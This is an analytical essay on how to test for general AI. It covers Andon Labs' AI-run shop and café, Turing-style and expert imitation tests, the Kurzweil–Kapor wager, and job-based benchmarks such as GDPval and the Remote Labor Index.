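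The assistants also decide more than their job title suggests. One of them, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", in an interview that Slashdot quotes. When Luna asks him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Still, Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

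An assistant's dismissal in summer 2026 shows how much a person can influence a decision that is nominally the AI's. The assistant had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy in its handbook, but the handbook dropped out of its limited working memory and the lateness went on for months. An Andon Labs employee eventually asked Luna to look up its policies, and Luna recommended a formal warning.

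The staff member then told Luna that there had already been several conversations about the lateness. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), the staff member also asked Luna to consider whether "this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this. Petersson admitted to TIME that the question was leading. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

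Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. In the same post, which The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes, the company conceded that this was "a single event" and that it had been involved. It also replayed the case on seven top models and found that most would have made the same decision. If the replay included the leading question, though, that result may show only that models follow the question's suggestion.

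Andon Labs wanted to know whether an AI could run the shop, but Luna needed the company's staff to remind it of its own rules and prompt it to apply them. A human manager might also have needed prompting from a superior. Suleyman's "minimal oversight" would cover reviewing the dismissal, but probably not suggesting it.

Luna's lenient management appears to have cost too little to explain much of the shop's losses, though TIME partly blamed it. One day in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an assistant opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". At average sales of $130 for an eight-hour day, the delay cost about $25 in sales. etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning. Even if each had been 91 minutes late, the lost sales would total less than $700. Rent, prices and the choice of stock matter much more.

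### How the shop differs from Suleyman's test

Andon Market matches Suleyman's test in its stake and in little else.

| | Suleyman's test | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Place of sale | A retail web platform | A shop with a street door |
| Target | $1 million | A profit |
| Time | A few months | Five months so far, on a three-year lease |
| Product | Invented by the AI | Mostly other companies' goods |
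| Model | Not specified | At least three Claude models in turn |
| Human help | Minimal oversight | Regular steering by staff |

Selling from a physical shop is a handicap. Rent and one assistant cost about $426 a day, more than three times the shop's average daily sales, and a small web seller could avoid both costs. The location also limits the number of customers, because people in other cities, such as Boston, can't drop in.

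On the other hand, Luna had a lot of free publicity. The shop's website advertises that it appeared on the front page of the New York Times and on NBC News. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after opening, says that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that novelty will bring them in only once. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes visitors who made a special trip after hearing about the experiment. An unknown shop with the same stock would probably have sold even less than $20,000.

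Luna's target was much easier than Suleyman's. Luna needed to finish with only $100,001, and the shop is still far below that. At $4,000 a month, the shop would take about 21 years to reach $1 million in sales, which is the loosest reading of Suleyman's instruction.

The shop is also a weak test of invention. It sells some ceramics and children's books from local artists and traders, but an employee told reporters that many of the other goods come from Amazon. The closest Luna has come to designing a product is its logo, a smiling face that it put on T-shirts, sweatshirts and mugs. Choosing good stock takes skill, but reselling books from Amazon for nearly twice the price doesn't require finding something that people want and can't already buy.

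In April, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6, which was more capable than Sonnet 4.6. Luna had moved to Opus 4.8 by the time of the dismissal and was running on Fable 5 during part of July. The founders had said from the start that they would keep switching to the best model available. This makes sense for running a shop, but it complicates the experiment. The shop made its loss while running on several models, and the season, staff and stock also changed, so the sales figures don't show whether the newer models did better.

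### What the loss shows

A single failure is weak evidence against an AI's ability, and this trial had no human shopkeeper for comparison. Many new shops lose money in their first months while they pay for fittings and attract customers. A person who opened a gift shop on the same street with the same rent might also have lost $40,000 by September. To find out, Andon Labs would have to lease another shop and have a person run it, although a record of what the previous tenants earned would help.

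It's also unclear how hard anyone was trying to sell. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs doesn't consider the shop a commercial venture and wants to document what agents do with real money and authority, including how they fail. The store lead told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." The shop also sends customers to a telephone instead of letting the assistant at the counter take their money, which a shop trying to maximize sales probably wouldn't do.

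The loss therefore doesn't show that AI can't run a profitable shop. Luna's mistakes are better evidence. It forgot a policy it had written, repeatedly misread the same electrical cover, and left busy weekends short of staff. Agents in the simulated businesses also repeated their mistakes, which makes it less likely that Luna's failures came from bad luck or a poor location. Luna's failures are strong evidence against the claim that the models it used could manage a small shop for months without supervision.

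A profit would also have been hard to interpret. If curious tourists had bought enough mugs to cover the rent, the shop would have met its target even though the handbook was still forgotten and staff were still correcting its mistakes.

Petersson suggests that kindness and profit may conflict. He told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless", and etailment reports that he cited tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Andon Market provides little evidence of such a conflict, since Luna's patience with late staff cost so little.

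### The Stockholm café and other ventures

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, and the division of labour is much the same. Fortune reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, while agents under it handled purchasing and customers.

Mona's mistakes came from not knowing what the kitchen could do. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also tried to solve the problem of spoiled tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put these items on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the orders.

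These errors matter for Suleyman's test even though it takes place online. An agent that orders a product from a factory also has to know things that nobody has written down, such as whether a box will fit through a letterbox. Mona had baristas to correct it before the eggs went into the oven, but an agent selling online with minimal oversight might learn about a similar mistake only from customer complaints.

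Like Andon Market, the café was told to make a profit, and both have struggled to do so, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. The online ventures run by Bottleneck Labs and in the Million-Bench resemble Suleyman's test more closely because they have no premises, but their agents worked with far less money and also failed to make a profit. The second phase of Project Vend remains the best result of these trials, but it depended on customers who worked in the same building as the refrigerator, and none of the businesses came near a tenfold return.

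In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, to outsiders as a research preview with a waiting list. Slashdot reports that Pion lets people hand over a business to agents with access to email, a phone, a bank account and a web browser. Andon Labs hopes outsiders will run experiments in many more fields than it could cover by itself.

To judge the agents by these experiments, outsiders would need a record of how often the owners stepped in. An owner who tells an agent to raise the price of a mug may not consider this help, and the accounts won't show the instruction.

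## Tests of passing for a human or an expert

None of the AI-run shops and ventures had a human rival working under the same conditions, so it is hard to know how well a person would have done. Turing's 1950 imitation game includes a human rival in every round.

### Turing's game

Turing began with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and asks written questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Both type their answers to hide their voices. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's place.

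Turing thought this a better question than "can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Written questions can cover almost any subject. They also separate intellectual from physical abilities, so an engineer doesn't have to give the machine human skin. In Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds checkmate in a chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, answering 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid detection.

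Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the criterion for passing.

Organisers of real contests have sometimes confused Turing's forecast with a pass mark. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) describes a University of Reading contest with 30 judges, five-minute interviews and a pass mark of 30%, apparently taken from the forecast. A program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave them a reason to excuse its odd answers.

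The standard modern form drops the man and the woman, and the judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person. Turing moved towards this version later in the paper, where a man takes the woman's part. The change affects the pass mark, because in the original game the machine only has to fool the interrogator as often as a man does. If men succeed 30% of the time, 30% is enough. In the modern form, a machine that judges can't distinguish from a person should win 50% of the time.

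Some researchers use a simpler, two-party form, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations. The figure was 22% for ELIZA, a 1966 program that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into replies. Judges took real people for human more often than either program.

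A score of 54% in this form of the test is hard to interpret because a judge can call everyone human. *Who are you?* describes a two-minute version with over 1.5 million players. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot, so they must have been right more often about people. This would happen if they tended to answer "human" when unsure. Making the judge choose which of two partners is human removes this bias.

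### The three-party study

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party form with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each game needed one interrogator and one human witness, with roles assigned at random, so about 140 people were judging at any time. Interrogators talked to a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The participants completed 1,023 games.

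Some of the models also received a persona prompt, an instruction to play a rather introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that three current systems reached a pass rate of at least 50% with suitable prompts. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the results of the main study and of a later one with 15-minute conversations.

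| System | Persona | Chosen as human, 5 minutes | Chosen as human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the persona, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from its instructions. GPT-4o, which played without a persona, scored slightly below ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that is clearly less intelligent. Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without a persona, which fails the standard test but would have satisfied Turing's forecast and won the Reading contest.

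A persona prompt is also a form of human help. Jones and Bergen tried several prompts on several models, chose one, and tested it in new games. The choice therefore shouldn't have inflated the scores much, but people still worked out how the machine should behave.

### How judges decide

Judges also mistake people for machines. Researchers call this the confederate effect, because contest organisers used to call the hidden humans "confederates". In a three-party game, a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects the real person, and this happened in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5. A machine can't be more human than a human, so such a high score suggests that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write. The score also depends on the hidden humans, because a bored student who types two-word replies makes the machine's task easier.

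Most judges in the study did little to test intelligence. Popular AI reports that linguistic style made up 27% of the reasons they gave for their verdicts and conversational flow another 23%. Only 12% of judges asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Some took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI assistant.

It is unclear which people make good judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent relationship between judges' accuracy and their age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations to test language models as judges. The judge's instructions may also matter, since someone looking for the machine may notice different things from someone looking for the person. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) therefore presents every pair of answers under both instructions and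 in both orders.

A Finnish trial from May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen 2026), gives more detail about which methods work. In the trial, 36 judges questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. Their accuracy was measured with an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total including undecided verdicts. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the judges do no better than chance.

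Judges who relied on language scored −0.35, so they would have done better by reversing their verdicts. In the researchers' example, a judge took a missing comma and a colloquial form like "gonna" as signs of a human author. Judges scored 0.14 when they looked for memories, feelings and tastes, and 0.29, the best result, when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. But they based only 24 of their 178 verdicts on such weaknesses, compared with 58 on language. Better-trained judges might therefore have caught the same model more often.

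### Longer conversations

A machine that relies on a few tricks should become easier to detect as a conversation goes on. In the 15-minute study, which had 205 participants and 396 games, ELIZA scored 17%, down from 23% in the earlier, shorter study, but Llama scored 56% in both. GPT-5 scored 59%, while GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, had scored 73% in the earlier study. Because the model changed, the lower score may have nothing to do with length. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found no significant effect of length when people read whole group discussions and tried to tell the human ones from those written by AI.

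The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail, partly because models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. They also let the model write its own persona prompt, to reduce the experimenters' influence. It passed anyway, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

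However, each judge asked only about five questions on average in these long games. The software also showed both answers at the same time and told the model to write about as many words as the human had, so judges couldn't use speed or length as a clue.

The pass mark was lenient too. The model passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier with fewer judges. The published identification ratio was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right roughly twice as often as wrong, close to the 70% accuracy in Turing's forecast. A larger trial might have found that judges did better than chance.

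The judges' own expertise can make the test harder. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier trial among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't discuss fear or the discipline of training convincingly. They report that second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. People of ordinary intelligence can therefore fail an imitation test because they belong to a different group, so a machine's failure doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

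### Feigenbaum's test for experts

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed replacing the ordinary judges in Turing's test with leading scientists. He objected that Turing's judge has to combine many aspects of intelligence into a single verdict, so a machine that could devise physical theories as well as Einstein would fail if it handled everyday language badly. He wanted to test the quality of reasoning separately from its breadth.

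The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies plays against the computer, and another member from the same field judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, then tries to pick out the human. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of scientists. The computer passes if at least one of the three judges can't reliably pick out the human.

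Small talk, jokes and spelling mistakes are of little use in Feigenbaum's test, because an astrophysicist who asks why a star's brightness varies wants an explanation. Feigenbaum would even let the organisers restrict the conversation to the jargon of the field, so that a machine wouldn't need a full command of ordinary language. The slang and shy personality that helped GPT-4.5 so much would then give a machine no advantage.

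A computer can pass this test by matching experts in astrophysics alone, even if it knows nothing about molecular biology and can't plan a birthday party. Passing shows great ability in one field but is little evidence of ability at most cognitive tasks. Requiring success in all three fields would help, but three technical subjects would still leave out most of what people do.

The pass mark also needs many rounds. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of spotting the computer and gives only one verdict. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is

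1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

so a computer that experts usually recognise would seem to pass about half the time. Feigenbaum's word "reliably" rules this out only if each judge plays often enough to reveal an 80% success rate.

He also proposed an extended version to test whether a computer can keep up with new research in its field. The computer takes the test twice over four years and has to pass once. This is one of the few imitation tests in which learning over years matters, but passing both times would be better evidence of that learning, because a computer that passed the first time and then learned nothing would still meet the requirement.

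Feigenbaum thought depth would be more manageable than breadth, because computer scientists understood reasoning better than how to build a huge store of everyday knowledge. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge by training on text, and they passed as ordinary people in casual conversation before anyone had built by hand the kind of expert he had in mind.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor wager

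The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Because they had money at stake, they tried to settle the test's conditions in advance. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be* gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human knowledge and culture are too broad for anyone to foresee when, or even whether, a machine could fool a judge.

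Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

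- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank at least equals that of two of the three foils.

Two hours is 24 times as long as a game in the main Jones and Bergen study, and the judge spends all of it with one candidate. The ranking prevents generous judges from passing a computer by calling everyone human. But even if judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils, it might come last by chance and fail.

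The number of attempts remains a weakness. If each judge independently has a chance *q* of being fooled, the chance that at least two of the three are fooled is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. At *q* = 30%, roughly Eugene Goostman's level, this is about 22%. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how to combine their results. If one success is enough, such a program would meet the first condition in about 52% of three-trial sessions, though the ranking should eliminate many of these passes. The committee will need to use its authority to write more detailed procedures.

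The rules also exclude people whose intelligence has been "enhanced" by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. This condition was easy to meet in 2002, but 83% of the people who registered for the Finnish trial used language models at least monthly. The committee will have to decide whether the rule excludes such people or only bars them from using chatbots during the interview.

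The wager is still open, and nobody appears to have announced a qualifying session or a settlement. The recent trials can't settle it because they were too short or had too few questions, and none used the wager's panel and ranking. Kurzweil himself has complained of "premature announcements" of a pass, but he still says the test is the right way to assess human-level intelligence if its rules are sound.

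### Whether imitation requires understanding

The best-known objection to Turing's test is that a machine could pass without understanding anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only follows rules for symbols, so a convincing conversation doesn't prove that it understands.

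A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole room, including the rule book, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand. Defenders of the reply think the memorised rules might produce understanding that Searle isn't aware of. More conversations with the room wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what understanding is.

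Turing had already answered a similar objection, that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling or knowing anything. He compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner suggests replacing "summer's day" in Shakespeare's line with "winter's day". The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that people mean a typical one. Turing thought that anyone who refused to count such answers as evidence would also have to doubt that other people think.

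In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block objected that behaviour alone doesn't make something intelligent, because it also matters how the behaviour is produced. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. It could pass the test, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers who wrote the lines. Such a machine is impossible to build. If the judge could continue in ten ways at only 100 points in a conversation, the machine would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that passes must therefore work more efficiently, which Block could accept without giving up his objection. Segersven and Henttonen add that calling a pass mere mimicry underestimates how much skill fluent conversation requires.

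Neither argument is a serious problem for a test of AGI as most people define it. A room that could do most cognitive tasks as well as people would be AGI by that definition, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. The bigger problem is that five minutes of chat covers very few tasks.

### Whether the test rewards human weakness

A machine can fail the imitation game by performing better than a person would. Turing called it "a very strong" objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly in the game. He replied that this needn't trouble anyone if a machine did manage to pass. He offered the game as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking.

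This reply doesn't deal with machines that pass by imitating faults. In 1991, the program that won the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, did so partly by imitating typing errors. Making convincing errors may take some skill, but few people would want an AI to get better at it. A developer who trained a model only to pass the test would spend time making it slower, vaguer and less helpful.

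Feigenbaum's test has less of this problem because expert judges expect correct answers, but it still has an upper limit. Feigenbaum noted that judges could easily tell an "ultraintelligent" computer from a leading scientist, because it would offer theories that no human had reached. Such a machine would have to hide its best ideas to pass. The business-venture test has no such limit, since customers don't mind if a shop is run better than any human could run it.

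### Comparison with a business venture

The main strength of an imitation test is its human control. The person and the machine answer the same judge in the same few minutes, so a difficult judge or an unusual topic affects both. The trials are also short. All 1,023 five-minute games took about 85 hours of conversation, whereas a single attempt at Suleyman's test would take months. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges, on tasks from conversation to describing pictures. With so many trials, luck is a much smaller concern than with a single profitable shop.

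But the machine only has to keep up a conversation, as Suleyman also complained. It doesn't have to finish a project, spend money or deal with the consequences of a bad decision weeks later. Even in the Kurzweil and Kapor wager, each interview ends after two hours. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, could probably have described a sensible attendance policy to any interrogator, but it forgot the store's actual attendance policy for months.

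Turing deliberately excluded this kind of evidence. In his game, witnesses may boast about their charm, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could claim to have turned $100,000 into $1 million, and the interrogator could not verify it.

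## Definitions by jobs and paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do. He reasoned that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including paid work. An employer can also demand practical demonstrations, which the interrogator in Turing's game could not.

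### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson scores machines by the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably, according to a long extract from his article in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) lists 22 examples from the more than 1,500 jobs in America's Job Bank, ranging from paralegal and proofreader to dishwasher and roofer's helper. At least eight of the 22 are manual jobs, so software without a robot body could do at most 14 of them, or 64%, however well it reasoned. For a later forecast, Nilsson set the threshold at around 80% of jobs, which such software could not reach on this sample.

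Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied that "humans do all of those things", so human-level AI must be able to do them too. But no single human does them all. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from an AI safety research institute, suggests testing machines with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It concedes that probably no person could pass a long list of these exams, but argues that an unusually skilled person with a lifetime to train for each job might pass nearly all of them, and that an AGI could train itself much faster. This defence depends on the system training itself, so the tester should also record how it learned each job, in case a developer trained it on the exam.

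Nilsson also wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, so a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could pass the test together. MIRI calls a bundle of narrow programs that is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most a "Kludge AI". A program can also do one impressive job without having general intelligence. The essay points out that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built its car partly by mapping almost every road in advance, while a human can drive in a town that nobody has mapped. To rule out such shortcuts, the test would have to require a single system to do jobs that its developer didn't know beforehand.

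Nilsson first required machines to be able to perform the jobs, then clarified that nobody had to actually automate them, partly because many of today's jobs would disappear, as buggy whip manufacturing did. As a result, a machine's result on the test also doesn't depend on unions, prices or the caution of employers.

### OpenAI's Charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to outperform humans, whereas Nilsson required acceptable work, and it uses "most" work as the threshold instead of measuring the fraction of jobs machines can do.

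A definition that uses "most" has to specify a unit, such as jobs, hours, wages or tasks, and a date. The date matters because when machines take over a task, its price usually falls and employers start paying people for other things. A system that could do most of the paid work of 2018 might therefore be able to do less than half of the paid work of 2035, even if it had lost none of its abilities.

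"Outperform" could mean to work better, faster or more cheaply. Suppose an AI translates contracts slightly worse than a professional but at 1% of the price. A company with a thousand routine contracts would probably choose the AI, but a company facing a lawsuit over one clause might not. Some survey definitions of machine intelligence avoid this ambiguity by requiring the machine to be both better and cheaper.

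The comparison with "humans" is vague too. *Pathways to AGI* notes that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person chosen at random or an average of humanity. Many workers also now use AI, and a system may easily beat an accountant with a spreadsheet but not one who uses the same system and corrects its mistakes.

"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that someone pays for. That includes cleaning and nursing, so a system without a body would have to do nearly all office work to do "most" of it. Sometimes people pay partly because a human does the work. Few football fans would pay to watch robots play, for example, and an AI might draft a perfect will but can't witness its signing.

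The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much supervision a system can need. Luna kept a shop open for months, but Andon Labs' staff had to remind it of its own attendance policy. Two readers could both understand the Charter correctly and still disagree about whether Luna was highly autonomous.

### Mann's economic Turing test

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a hiring test for it. According to *Pathways to AGI*, an agent passes his "economic Turing test" for a particular job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann considers AI transformative once it can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. He measures work by pay and sets the threshold at half, which settles two of the questions the Charter leaves open. He also replaces the Charter's "outperform" with an employer's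 decision to hire.

Employers make good judges because they risk their own money. They care whether a worker answers emails and admits mistakes, which a vocational exam may not cover. Not telling them that the worker is a machine also keeps prejudice from affecting their decision, much as some orchestras audition musicians behind a screen.

But secrecy brings back a problem of the imitation game, because the agent has to hide that it is a machine. If it finished a week's report in four minutes, it would have to wait before sending it to avoid suspicion. It would also need an excuse for never meeting anyone in person. No current robot could pass for a human nurse, so the test is effectively limited to remote jobs, even though its threshold is a share of all jobs, measured by pay.

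The employer may also decide too soon, since a failure like Luna's neglect of its attendance policy can take months to show. Each job would therefore need a long trial, and several employers in case one is careless. The employers could agree in advance that some candidates will be AIs, without learning which ones. This would avoid deceiving them about the experiment, though it might make them unusually suspicious.

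### One system, four scores

The choice of unit can change whether a system counts as AGI, even when everyone agrees on what the system can do. For example, an economy might have 100 workers in three occupations, and an AI that beats people at some of their tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks in the job | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistant | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million | 25 | 5 |
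| Receptionist | 20 | $35,000 | $0.7 million | 15 | 11 |
| Software developer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 10 | 10 |

The AI can take over a whole job only in software, which is one of the three occupations (33%) on a list like Nilsson's. Software accounts for 20% of the jobs and $3.0 million of the $5.5 million in pay (55%). The AI also does 26 of the 50 tasks (52%) better than people. It therefore outperforms people at "most" work if work is measured by pay or tasks, but not by occupations or jobs. It would reach Mann's threshold if employers hired it as a developer.

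Neither pass is secure. If the task list's author had split "help the client bathe" into running the bath, washing and drying, there would be 52 tasks, and the AI would do exactly half of them, which isn't "most". The score by pay depends on the developers' salaries. If competition from the AI pushed them below $125,000, software would account for less than half of all pay, and the AI would no longer qualify. A definition weighted by pay therefore needs to use wages from a fixed year, preferably one before the AI came into use.

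### SWE-Lancer and GDPval

Testing an AI in 1,500 jobs would be impractical, so researchers take samples of paid work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, uses more than 1,400 software tasks from the freelance platform Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. They range from $50 bug fixes to new features worth $32,000. In some tasks the model writes code, and tests written by software engineers check it by operating the program as a user would. In others the model acts as a manager choosing between freelancers' proposals, and succeeds if it picks the one the original manager chose.

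In the SWE-Lancer benchmark, a model "earns" the price of every freelance software engineering task it completes. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000 of a possible $1 million. That maximum happens to equal the target in Suleyman's test, but the earnings are only a score, because the clients had already paid someone else for the work. SWE-Lancer covers only one occupation, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could do most paid work.

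GDPval, which OpenAI published later in 2025, is much broader. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), its designers started with the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy and picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote that meets international health standards. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

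At launch, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, won 50% and tied 21%, so it matched or beat the professional in most comparisons but did not "outperform" the professional in most of them.

GDPval scores may also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Over half the tasks involve research and depend on web access. About 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

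### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied examples of their past work. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, the researchers had 240. Each project includes a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. One project was to use photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations.

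Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that meet this standard is the automation rate. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists poor quality in 45.6% of the early failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%, with some projects failing in more than one way.

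Results from July 2026 are much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 (38 of 240 projects), compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early accounts, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5. With so few projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21% because of sampling error alone. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by just five projects, so their order is uncertain.

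Some of the improvement probably comes from the harness. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, a time limit of one hour and little relevant software. The new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The Center for AI Safety also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, three times as much as the others, because it costs more to run. But Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with an earlier round of harness upgrades, so much of the rise probably comes from better models.

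Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It ranked the models correctly but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%. An AI judge can overrate work whose flaws are visible only in 3D software, which AI agents still find hard to operate. For example, when asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that couldn't have produced it.

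Human evaluators may also disagree about borderline work. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them, but when almost all work fails, evaluators will agree often by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would agree about 94% of the time.

### Why the two tests give such different scores

GPT-5.2 has taken both tests, though at different effort settings.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
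|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | Video, audio, design and 3D models |
| What counts as success | Better than the professional's work, or a tie | At least as good as the professional's work |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

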